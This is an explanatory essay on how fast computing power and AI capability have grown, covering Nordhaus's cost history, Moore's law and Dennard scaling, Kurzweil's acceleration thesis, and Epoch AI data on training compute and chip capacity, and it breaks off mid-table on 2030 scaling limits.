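# The growth of machine power and intelligence: how fast it is, whether it is accelerating, and whether it amounts to a technological revolution

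## What does it mean for machine power and intelligence to grow, and for the growth to speed up?

Machine power is the amount of calculation computers can do. Machine intelligence is the range and difficulty of the tasks machines can do, from playing chess to writing software. Both have grown since the first electronic computers. The AI systems of the 2020s have led many people to call the present a technological revolution, and some to argue that growth is accelerating. These claims need careful checking because power and intelligence are measured in different units, and the words "accelerating" and "revolution" each have more than one meaning.

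### Power, intelligence and the machines in question

The usual unit of machine power is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on two decimal numbers. A machine's speed is the number of operations it performs per second (written FLOPS), and its price-performance is the number it performs per dollar, adjusted for inflation. Total computation is the amount people use, on one project or across all the world's chips. These quantities can grow at different rates, since a company that buys ten times as many chips has ten times the computation even if no chip became faster or cheaper. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that the builders of weather models, chess programs and other systems paid to raise their computing power faster than the hardware improved.

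Intelligence has no such unit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that researchers disagree about what to measure. Most count the tasks a system can do, while some, such as the AI researcher François Chollet, think intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new tasks. Task performance is easier to test, so nearly all the available data describe it.

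Most of the recent data concern language models. A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, and a large language model is one that has learned from a great deal of text how to write, translate or answer questions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how developers make one in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The model is a network of simple linked units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each link. Training means repeatedly adjusting the weights using examples. It starts with pre-training on an enormous amount of material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Training compute, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole run.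 It is measured in FLOP and does not depend on how quickly the run finished. Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are standardised tests with a fixed set of tasks. Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in real work.

### Why ten times the power need not give ten times the intelligence

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions they lead to. If each player has ten plausible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means judging 10,000 positions. Looking six moves ahead means judging a million, which is a hundred times as much work for two more moves of foresight.

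Thompson and colleagues collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, the rating system for chess players. That is about half the gap between a master and a grandmaster. In other fields, a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points in the board game Go, an improvement of a third of a degree in the accuracy of three-day weather forecasts, and a gain of 6.7 points out of 100 in predicting the shapes of proteins. Across the five fields they studied, computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance.

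The relationship has a simple form:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computation)

If computation grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, and performance climbs in a straight line. Chess programs used about 38% more computation each year. The base-10 logarithm of 1.38 is 0.14, and multiplying that by 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation gives 34 points a year, close to the 37.6 that the programs gained. The fit probably overstates the contribution of hardware somewhat, because programmers also found better methods over the same decades and a simple correlation cannot fully separate the two.

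Language models show a related pattern. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best attainable benchmark scores follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of pre-training computation, flattening near the top. Some flattening is unavoidable, since no score can pass 100%. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) make a stronger argument for diminishing returns in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. In their mathematical model of systems that learn to predict the next piece of text from a fixed kind of data, extra computation eventually improves performance so little that developers with small budgets nearly match the leaders.

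There is a good reply to this, which is that a small gain on one scale can be a huge gain on another. Suppose a task has many steps, a single error ruins it, and a model gets each step right with probability p. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the task length H at which the model succeeds with probability s:

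H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Suppose the required chance of completing the whole task, s, is one half. A model that is right 90% of the time per step can then handle a task of between six and seven steps. At 99% it can handle about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer.

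Real models do not fit the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models became more error-prone once their own mistakes were in the text before them. Models that reason at length before answering did not become more error-prone in this way. Still, larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even where both were almost perfect on the first step. So how good the returns to computing power look depends a good deal on what people measure.

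### The shapes that growth can take

Ord sets out the main kinds of growth with one equation, in which A is the growing quantity and k and r are constants:

rate of change of A = k × Aʳ

With r = 0, A rises by the same amount each year, which is linear growth. With r = 1, A rises in proportion to its size, which is exponential growth, and its doubling time stays constant. With r above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A approaches infinity at a finite date, which is hyperbolic growth.

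On an ordinary chart, equal heights represent equal amounts, while on a logarithmic chart they represent equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000.

| Kind of growth | Example | On an ordinary chart | On a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Straight line | Rises, then flattens |
| Exponential | 10, 20, 40, 80 | Bends upward | Straight line |
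| Superexponential | 10, 20, 60, 240 | Bends upward more sharply | Bends upward |
| Hyperbolic | Doubles after 2 years, then 1 year, then 6 months | Becomes vertical at a finite date | Becomes vertical at the same date |
| S-shaped | 1, 3, 8, 21, 45, 71, 88, 96 | Slow, then steep, then flat | Nearly straight, then bends over to flat |

The standard example of exponential growth is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per processor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years.

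Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case of superexponential growth. In the hyperbolic example in the table, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take 4 years in total. Much superexponential growth is less extreme. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the growth rate would rise for ever, but the curve would never become vertical. He also doubts that anyone who works with hyperbolic models expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Such a model must stop being accurate by the date at which its curve goes vertical.

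S-shaped (or logistic) growth needs a ceiling, K:

rate of change of A = kA − kA²/K

While A is much smaller than K, the subtracted term is negligible and the curve is almost exactly exponential. Forecasters therefore can't tell from early data whether growth is exponential or the start of an S-curve, and anyone who extends an exponential trend is assuming that the ceiling is still far away.

Analysts quote some trends as doubling times and others as yearly multiples. The conversion is:

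yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every 9 months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. It estimates that the record size for a single AI data centre doubles every 7 months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. A doubling time of 4 months would mean 8-fold growth a year. Over five years, a 9-month doubling time multiplies a quantity by about 100, a 7-month one by about 380, and a 4-month one by about 33,000. An error of a few months in an estimated doubling time can therefore make a five-year forecast badly wrong.

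### Larger gains or a higher growth rate

When people say that progress is accelerating, some mean that each year adds more than the year before. Others mean that the growth rate itself is rising, so that the doubling time is getting shorter. The quantity in this table adds more every year, but its growth rate never changes:

| Year | Quantity | Gain over the year | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
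| 0 | 100 | | | |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100% | 12 months |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 100% | 12 months |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 100% | 12 months |
| 4 | 1,600 | 800 | 100% | 12 months |

Yearly gains get larger in any exponential growth, so larger gains are weak evidence of anything unusual. The unqualified word "acceleration" is better kept for a rising growth rate, which appears as an upward-bending line on a logarithmic chart.

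Yearly gains can even increase while the growth rate falls, so reports of record increases and reports of a slowdown can both be right. Epoch AI estimates that additions of AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions start at 1, they rise to 6, 15 and then 37.5. The yearly gains increase from 5 to 9 to 22.5, although the doubling time lengthens from under 5 months to 9.

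That is enough for machine power, because a count of operations has a true zero and "twice as many" has only one meaning. Intelligence is harder, because whether its growth is linear or exponential can depend on the scale used. Ord explains that Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year, which is linear growth in Elo but exponential growth of about 24% a year in the odds. Both descriptions are correct, and there may be no fact about which scale is the natural one.

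Anyone who claims that machine intelligence is accelerating therefore has to say which scale they are using. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether progress on several scales has been faster than a straight-line trend. One of those scales is the logarithm of the length of task that AI systems can complete. A straight line on this scale means that task length is growing exponentially, and an upward bend means that the doubling time is shrinking. Without the logarithm, even ordinary exponential growth would have counted as faster than a straight line.

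Even growth that appears to head towards infinity can result from the choice of scale. Ord gives the example of a system whose average time between failures rises hyperbolically, while its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100%.

### Three tests of a revolution

One meaning of "technological revolution" is an unusually fast change in the technology itself. This speed test involves comparing the technology's growth rate with a baseline, such as its own past growth or the growth of other technologies. It doesn't measure the machines' effects on the rest of society, since a component could double in performance every few months and still matter to hardly anyone outside the laboratory.

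Growth can also mean that a technology spreads through the whole economy. Economists call such a technology general-purpose, and *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists the usual criteria: many kinds of industries can use it, it keeps improving, and it works together with other innovations. Steam engines, electricity and computers are standard examples. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out that a technology can change history without spreading this way. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy, but few people would call them general-purpose. They also note that the productivity gains from a general-purpose technology often arrive late, after many complementary inventions, so weak early gains do not show that a technology isn't general-purpose.

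The most demanding meaning is a lasting change in economic growth, like the one that began with the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (Mokyr, in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change*) writes that output per person has risen over the past two centuries in a sustained way, as it never had before, and that scholars generally use "the Industrial Revolution" for the start of that rise. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone borrow another of Mokyr's descriptions, a "phase transition" after which the economy follows different dynamics. They argue that electricity and the internal combustion engine don't meet this standard, because neither changed the path of human welfare on that scale by itself. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition of "transformative AI" applies a similar standard, requiring a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

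The growth test has problems too. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, reports complaints that the term "Industrial Revolution" is too vague to be useful, or that it wrongly suggests a change as sudden as the French Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the Industrial Revolution in Britain from the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, so a change can pass the growth test and still take a hundred years. The test is also slow to apply, because it takes decades of output figures to establish that a rise in economic growth has lasted, whereas a bend in the trend of computing power can become visible within a few years.

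## How fast has computing power grown since the first machines, and did that growth speed up?

Until about 1900, people did nearly all arithmetic by hand. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus used data on 253 devices to trace the cost of calculation from manual arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. Growth in computing power per dollar sped up over that period in two jumps, with a long slowdown between them.

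### From clerks to computers

Nordhaus measured computing power against hand calculation. One unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. A machine rated at 1,000 does the same kind of work a thousand times as fast.

Machines of different eras did different work, so no single test covers them all. Almost every commercial calculator before the Second World War could only add, and Nordhaus rated them by their addition speed. For computers from the war to about 1975, he used a formula that also counted memory, the length of the numbers and the time needed to move data in and out. For later computers, he used benchmark programs, which include file compression, chess and image recognition. He then joined these measures into one series.

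Errors could build up wherever the series switches from one measure to another. As a check, a colleague timed a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer on plain arithmetic. It took 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications and 315 seconds to do a trillion additions. Nordhaus put these times into a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

computing power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

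The formula's numerator grows with the amount of information the machine handles in each operation. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication, which is about 16 seconds for the clerk. By this formula the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk, close to the 410 billion given by the joined series.

The early machines were a modest improvement on calculating by hand. In 1909 Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, reported that a clerk needed nine minutes to add a set of figures by hand and a minute and a half with its calculator. In 1946 a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five contests in Tokyo. Nordhaus estimates that the best machines before the Second World War were between 10 and 100 times as fast as hand calculation.

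The gains after the war were far larger. By 2006 computers were about 2 trillion times as fast as a person with a pencil. Allowing for inflation, a dollar bought 7 trillion times as much calculation as it had in 1850. Wages had also risen, so an hour's wages bought 73 trillion times as much.

Nordhaus gives the fall in cost for each period as a logarithmic rate. Dividing 0.693 by that rate gives the doubling time in years, so his figures convert as follows:

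| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing (logarithmic rate) | Time for price-performance to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 14 months |

The best-fitting date for the first break is 1944, when electronic computers began to replace mechanical calculators, although the data can't separate that year from those on either side. The second jump came in the mid-1980s. Between the two, the doubling time more than doubled, and Nordhaus could not establish why. Measurements from 1945 to 1985 alone would have suggested that progress in computing was slowing down.

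The pre-war rate is the least certain number in the table. Nordhaus found 32 devices from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. When he compared typical machines from different periods instead of fitting a trend, he found that the cost of computing fell by 1% to 4% a year before the war. The later speed-up is still well established, because a threefold error is tiny compared with the improvement that followed.

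Official statistics show much slower improvement. In US government indexes, the real price of computers fell by around 20% a year from 1969 to 2004, while by Nordhaus's measure the cost of computing power fell by about 51% a year over nearly the same period. Part of the reason is that a computer contains much more than its processor. In late 2005 a Dell desktop sold for $809, of which the Intel processor accounted for $218. The disk drives, the case and the assembly did not get cheaper nearly as fast. Nordhaus also points out that the official indexes tracked components and did not measure performance directly.

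He warns against treating growth in computing power as growth in welfare, even on his own faster figures. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so the same rate of improvement mattered far less to the economy in 1945 than in 2000.

### How smaller transistors made faster computers

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, holds many of them on one piece of silicon. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year since the integrated circuit was invented. He meant the number that gave the lowest cost per component, and he expected it to reach about 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Nordhaus gives the revised figure as 18 months, a common version of Moore's law.

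Moore's law counts transistors and says nothing directly about speed. The link is a set of rules that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974, now known as Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly:

power = capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

Capacitance is the amount of charge the transistor has to move for each volt. If engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage by the same proportion, capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power, which is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × switching rate, falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Its area also falls by about half, so twice as many transistors fit in the same space without the chip giving off more heat. With twice the transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, the chip can do nearly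 three times as much work.

This stopped working in the mid-2000s, because a transistor that runs on a very low voltage leaks current even when switched off. Engineers could still shrink transistors, but they could no longer lower the voltage to match. In the formula, power per transistor is now 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, about the same as before, while the area still halves, so heat per square millimetre would double with every generation.

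So manufacturers mostly stopped raising clock speeds. The typical machine in Nordhaus's data ran at 182 million cycles a second in the 1990s and at 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. The processor in that 2005 Dell ran at 3 billion, and processors twenty years later still run at a few billion.

### Parallel chips and shorter numbers

The number of transistors kept rising, and designers used them to build chips with many processors that work at the same time. This design does little to speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. It suits computer graphics, where a chip can calculate thousands of points on the screen separately, and AI, where running a neural network is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for games, became the main tool for training AI.

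Epoch AI examined 47 chips used for AI between 2010 and 2023 and 1,948 other GPUs from 2006 to 2021. In both groups, the speed of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is precise to about seven decimal digits, doubled about every 2.3 years. That is close to the pace of Moore's law.

AI developers found that their models still work well with less precise numbers. Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles how many operations a chip can do per second. Since 2017, chips have also had special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. The average AI chip in Epoch AI's 2023 data ran about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on these circuits as with 32-bit numbers, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit whole numbers.

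The effect is easy to see in two of Nvidia's leading chips, using Epoch AI's figures for peak speed:

| Chip | 32-bit operations per second | 16-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 9.3 trillion | 19 trillion |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 80 trillion | 2,500 trillion |
| Increase | About 9 times | About 130 times |

Most of the improvement for AI over those nine years therefore came from specialised circuits and shorter number formats. A large part of that improvement can't be repeated. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated in November 2026) notes that common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little or no room to go further.

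Peak speed also overstates how fast chips run in practice. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the rate at which chips can fetch numbers from memory doubled only about every four years, so processors increasingly wait for data. AI training typically ran at 20% to 70% of a chip's peak speed.

### Has growth kept accelerating?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) made the best-known case for acceleration in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century on a logarithmic chart, and the line bent upward. He estimated that speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

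Kurzweil attributes the speedup to feedback. Engineers use each generation of machines to design the next, and computing attracts more money as it gets cheaper. He argues that each technique eventually reaches its limits and another replaces it, as relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits each replaced an earlier one. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technique to take over.

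Moravec had drawn similar charts. In a 1998 paper, he estimated that computing power doubled every two years in the decades after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

Nordhaus's data match both men's figures for the 1990s but show a different pattern of growth before then. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time for 1910–1950 implies an improvement of about 10,000 times. In Nordhaus's figures, the cost of computing fell only about 120-fold between the typical machine of 1900–1939 and the typical machine of the 1950s, and nearly all of that fall came after 1940. Some of the difference may come from Kurzweil's choice of famous machines, which were often the best of their day. His broad periods also hide the slowdown between 1955 and 1985, which is hard to reconcile with a law of steady acceleration.

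Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested statistically whether growth was faster than exponential. They used six data series that Koh and Magee had published in 2006, covering data storage, data transmission and calculation, each measured by performance and performance per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only devices that beat everything before them. Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale and concluded that growth was roughly exponential.

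Nagy and colleagues fitted Ord's growth equation, which allows the growth rate to change over time. If its exponent r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × (r − 1) years each year. With r = 1.1, it would shrink by about 25 days a year. In all six series r was above 1 by a statistically significant margin, so they rejected constant exponential growth.

They then tried two other models. One was a single break, where exponential growth switches once from one steady rate to a higher one. The other was Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. A more flexible curve always fits better, so they compared the models on scores that penalise extra parameters. The single break scored better than the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbolic curve in four. But the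 differences were too small to show which model was best.

A single break in the growth rate and hyperbolic growth look alike in past data but imply very different futures. With a single break, growth sped up once and then settled at a new constant rate. Hyperbolic growth would have been speeding up all along, and that acceleration had to stop before the curve went vertical. The paper is strong evidence that computing progressed faster in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but weak evidence that the doubling time was still shrinking at the end of the period it covers.

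All of these claims also rest on data that end by 2006. Moravec's charts stop in the late 1990s, Kurzweil's in about 2000 and Nordhaus's in 2006, and the series that Nagy and colleagues used can't go past 2006 either. The data therefore include the very fast growth of 1985–2005 but almost none of what followed the end of Dennard scaling.

From the mid-2000s, the official US price index for processors fell much more slowly than before, and economists disagree about whether rapid progress continued or faded. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that the slowdown was largely a fault in the index, which followed the price of each model over time. Intel used to cut the price of an old model when a better one came out, and the index captured those cuts. Later, Intel left old prices mostly unchanged, so the index missed improvements that reached buyers through new models. Kenneth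 Flamm, using other evidence on prices and costs, concluded that much of the slowdown was real. Neither view implies that progress was still accelerating.

The GPU data are a more direct test of Kurzweil's prediction. If his pattern had continued after 2001, the doubling time would have dropped well below one year. For AI chips released between 2010 and 2023, Epoch AI found that 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 2.9. That is about twice as long as Nordhaus's figure for 1985–2006. Counting the gains from number formats shorter than 32 bits would reduce the doubling time, but hardly enough to match the prediction.

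Kurzweil was right, though, that a new technique would keep computing power growing. When clock speeds stalled, parallel chips took over much as he predicted, and growth continued.

### What a dollar buys now

The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown faster since 2023 than over the longer period since the early 2010s. Epoch AI divides the total performance of AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. After inflation, this measure grew by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s. The new measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so doing more operations on proportionally shorter numbers does not count as an improvement.

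The evidence that this is a new acceleration is thin. The trend covers only twelve quarters, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the average depends heavily on a single new generation. The new trend is also measured differently from the older one, since it counts what buyers bought rather than comparing chips at their release prices.

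A comparison over a longer period suggests a steady pace. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, performs about 200 times as well as the P100 did in 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much, making it 37 times as cost-effective. Cost-effectiveness therefore doubled about every 1.7 years over those nine years, the same as the recent trend.

The energy efficiency of chips has improved at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the number of 16-bit operations per second per watt doubles about every two years. The company's November 2026 overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be 29% a year. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a rate of improvement between those two. Total AI computing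 capacity has grown much faster than price-performance or efficiency, because companies also buy more chips every year.

### What $1,000 bought, from the 1950s to 2026

Nordhaus's cost figures show how much calculation a fixed sum would buy at different times. He prices a million units of calculation, the amount a person with a pencil does in 278 hours. In 2006 prices, a million units cost $458 by hand and 76 cents on the typical machine of the 1950s (his table prints $76.40, but his growth rates show that the decimal point is misplaced). Dividing $1,000 by these costs, and counting 2,000 hours as a working year, gives the first four rows below.

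The last row takes more steps:

1. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought 1,400 trillion. Dividing by 16 gives about 88 trillion 16-bit operations per second.
2. Nordhaus charges 20% of a machine's price for each year of ownership and assumes 2,000 hours of use a year. On those terms, $1,000 pays for 10,000 hours on $1,000 worth of chips, or about 3 × 10²¹ operations.
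3. He counts one floating-point operation on a 2006 supercomputer as roughly 475 of his units. This gives about 1.5 × 10²⁴ units.

| When | What $1,000 of computing bought, in working years of hand calculation |
|---|---|
| By hand | 0.3 |
| 1950s | 180 |
| 1980s | 2.9 million |
| 2000–2006 | 1 trillion |
| End of 2025 | Up to 200,000 trillion |

If the 49% trend continued, the last figure would be half as large again by the end of 2026.

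The last row is an upper limit. It uses peak speeds, leaves out the cost of electricity and the rest of the server, and treats a 16-bit operation as equal to the operations on longer numbers that supercomputers perform. It also mixes 2025 dollars with 2006 dollars, which changes the result by less than a factor of two.

From the 1980s to 2000–2006, the amount of calculation that $1,000 bought rose about 340,000-fold. Over the next two decades it rose at most 200,000-fold, and only for work that suits AI chips. Measured by the GB300's speed at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it rose several thousand-fold. That is still a doubling roughly every 22 months, about the pace of the late 1960s and early 1970s.

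## How fast is the computing devoted to AI growing, and what limits it?

AI chip performance per dollar has been rising by about half each year, but the computation devoted to AI has grown much faster. Companies made up the difference by spending more, and they can't keep raising their spending that quickly for long. The growth rate of the world's AI computing capacity has slowed since 2023, although the amount added each year is still increasing.

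### Spending does most of the work

The computation that a company uses is the product of three things:

computation used = money spent × computation per dollar × share of time in use

The growth in computing power is the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a 3.5-fold yearly rise in the cost of training a frontier language model, meaning one of the largest of its time, and a 1.49-fold yearly rise in chip performance per dollar. The product is 5.2, close to the 5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measures in training compute. The same calculation works for the world as a whole. Capital spending by the biggest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5, which matches the yearly growth in AI capacity sold each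 quarter. These estimates cover different periods, so the close matches are partly luck.

Under Moore's law, computing power doubles every two years, so it grows less than sixfold in five. At the rates above, better chips multiply training compute by about 7 over five years, and rising budgets multiply it by about 500.

Keeping hardware in use for a larger share of the time can't sustain growth for long, because that share can't pass 100%. A company that went from 40% to 100% would get 2.5 times as much computing, a one-time gain equal to about seven months of growth at 5-fold a year.

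Spending is limited too. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost about $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If the cost of the largest training run kept rising 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about $260 billion in 2030 and $3 trillion in 2032. By 2035 it would be nearly $140 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year. If budgets instead stopped growing, better chips alone would raise training compute about 1.5-fold a year.

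### The record of training runs

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than 11-fold a year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, used data on more systems and found a doubling time of about six months. Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* reports a doubling time of 21 months before about 2010, close to Moore's law, and roughly six months since.

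Training compute has grown more slowly than the 2018 figure of a doubling every 3.4 months. Training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 million times as much computation as training AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made deep learning famous in 2012. Over eleven years, that is a doubling every five months. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced an increase of about 500 billion times. So growth in training compute sped up once, around 2010, when developers began to buy far more hardware for each system, but it hasn't kept speeding up.

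Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% range of 4-fold to 6-fold a year. Recent data are thin because the leading companies no longer publish the figures. The largest training run of known size, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, used about 2 × 10²⁵, so the maximum rose about 4-fold a year between them. The LessWrong forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the frontier models of 2026, which would mean growth of 3.5-fold to 4-fold a year since GPT-4. None of this points to acceleration, and growth may have slowed slightly.

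The best models were also not always the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, and GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason at length, which made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, which could now be matched with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

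Developers therefore first expanded the computing used for post-training, which was a small share of the total, by one estimate tenfold every four months. Once post-training becomes a large share, the whole training run has to grow again. Epoch AI expected that to happen with GPT-6. The LessWrong estimate for 2026 fits that expectation but is only a guess.

### How many chips the world has

Adding up the computing power of different chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

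In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia and Google together account for about 90,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and about 530,000 a year later. This sixfold growth came from a rush for chips set off by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024, growth has been about 2.5-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is an average that includes the 2023 rush.

The amount of AI computing power added each quarter is still growing. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's chip partner Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is nearly four times the computing power that Nvidia and Google together sold in the last quarter of 2023.

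Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the change is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

All these figures count peak arithmetic, which is a poor guide to some kinds of work, such as running AI agents that carry out long tasks in many steps. Running a finished model is called inference. For each new token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, the chip has to fetch stored data about the text so far. When that text is very long, as it can be for an agent, the speed and size of the memory matter as much as the arithmetic.

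Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) compares all the AI chips sold up to mid-2025 with all those sold up to mid-2026. Their combined peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1). According to a Russian press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Epoch AI calculates how many requests a chip could serve at once if each had 262,000 tokens of stored text and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The calculation also accounts for memory, the links between chips and support for short number formats.

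By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 does 8 times as much as its H200, a far bigger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which supplied about 73% of the world's agentic capacity in mid-2026 but only half of its peak arithmetic. Real performance can fall well short of the calculation. When Epoch AI checked the calculation against the model Kimi K3, the GB300 produced about half the predicted output.

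Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will fall from 4.6-fold a year towards 3.3-fold. The next generation of chips also brings a smaller improvement, about 2.2-fold from Nvidia's GB300 to its VR200.

### Power, chips and memory

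Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, asked how large a training run would be physically possible by the end of the decade. Its ranges were:

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electric power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
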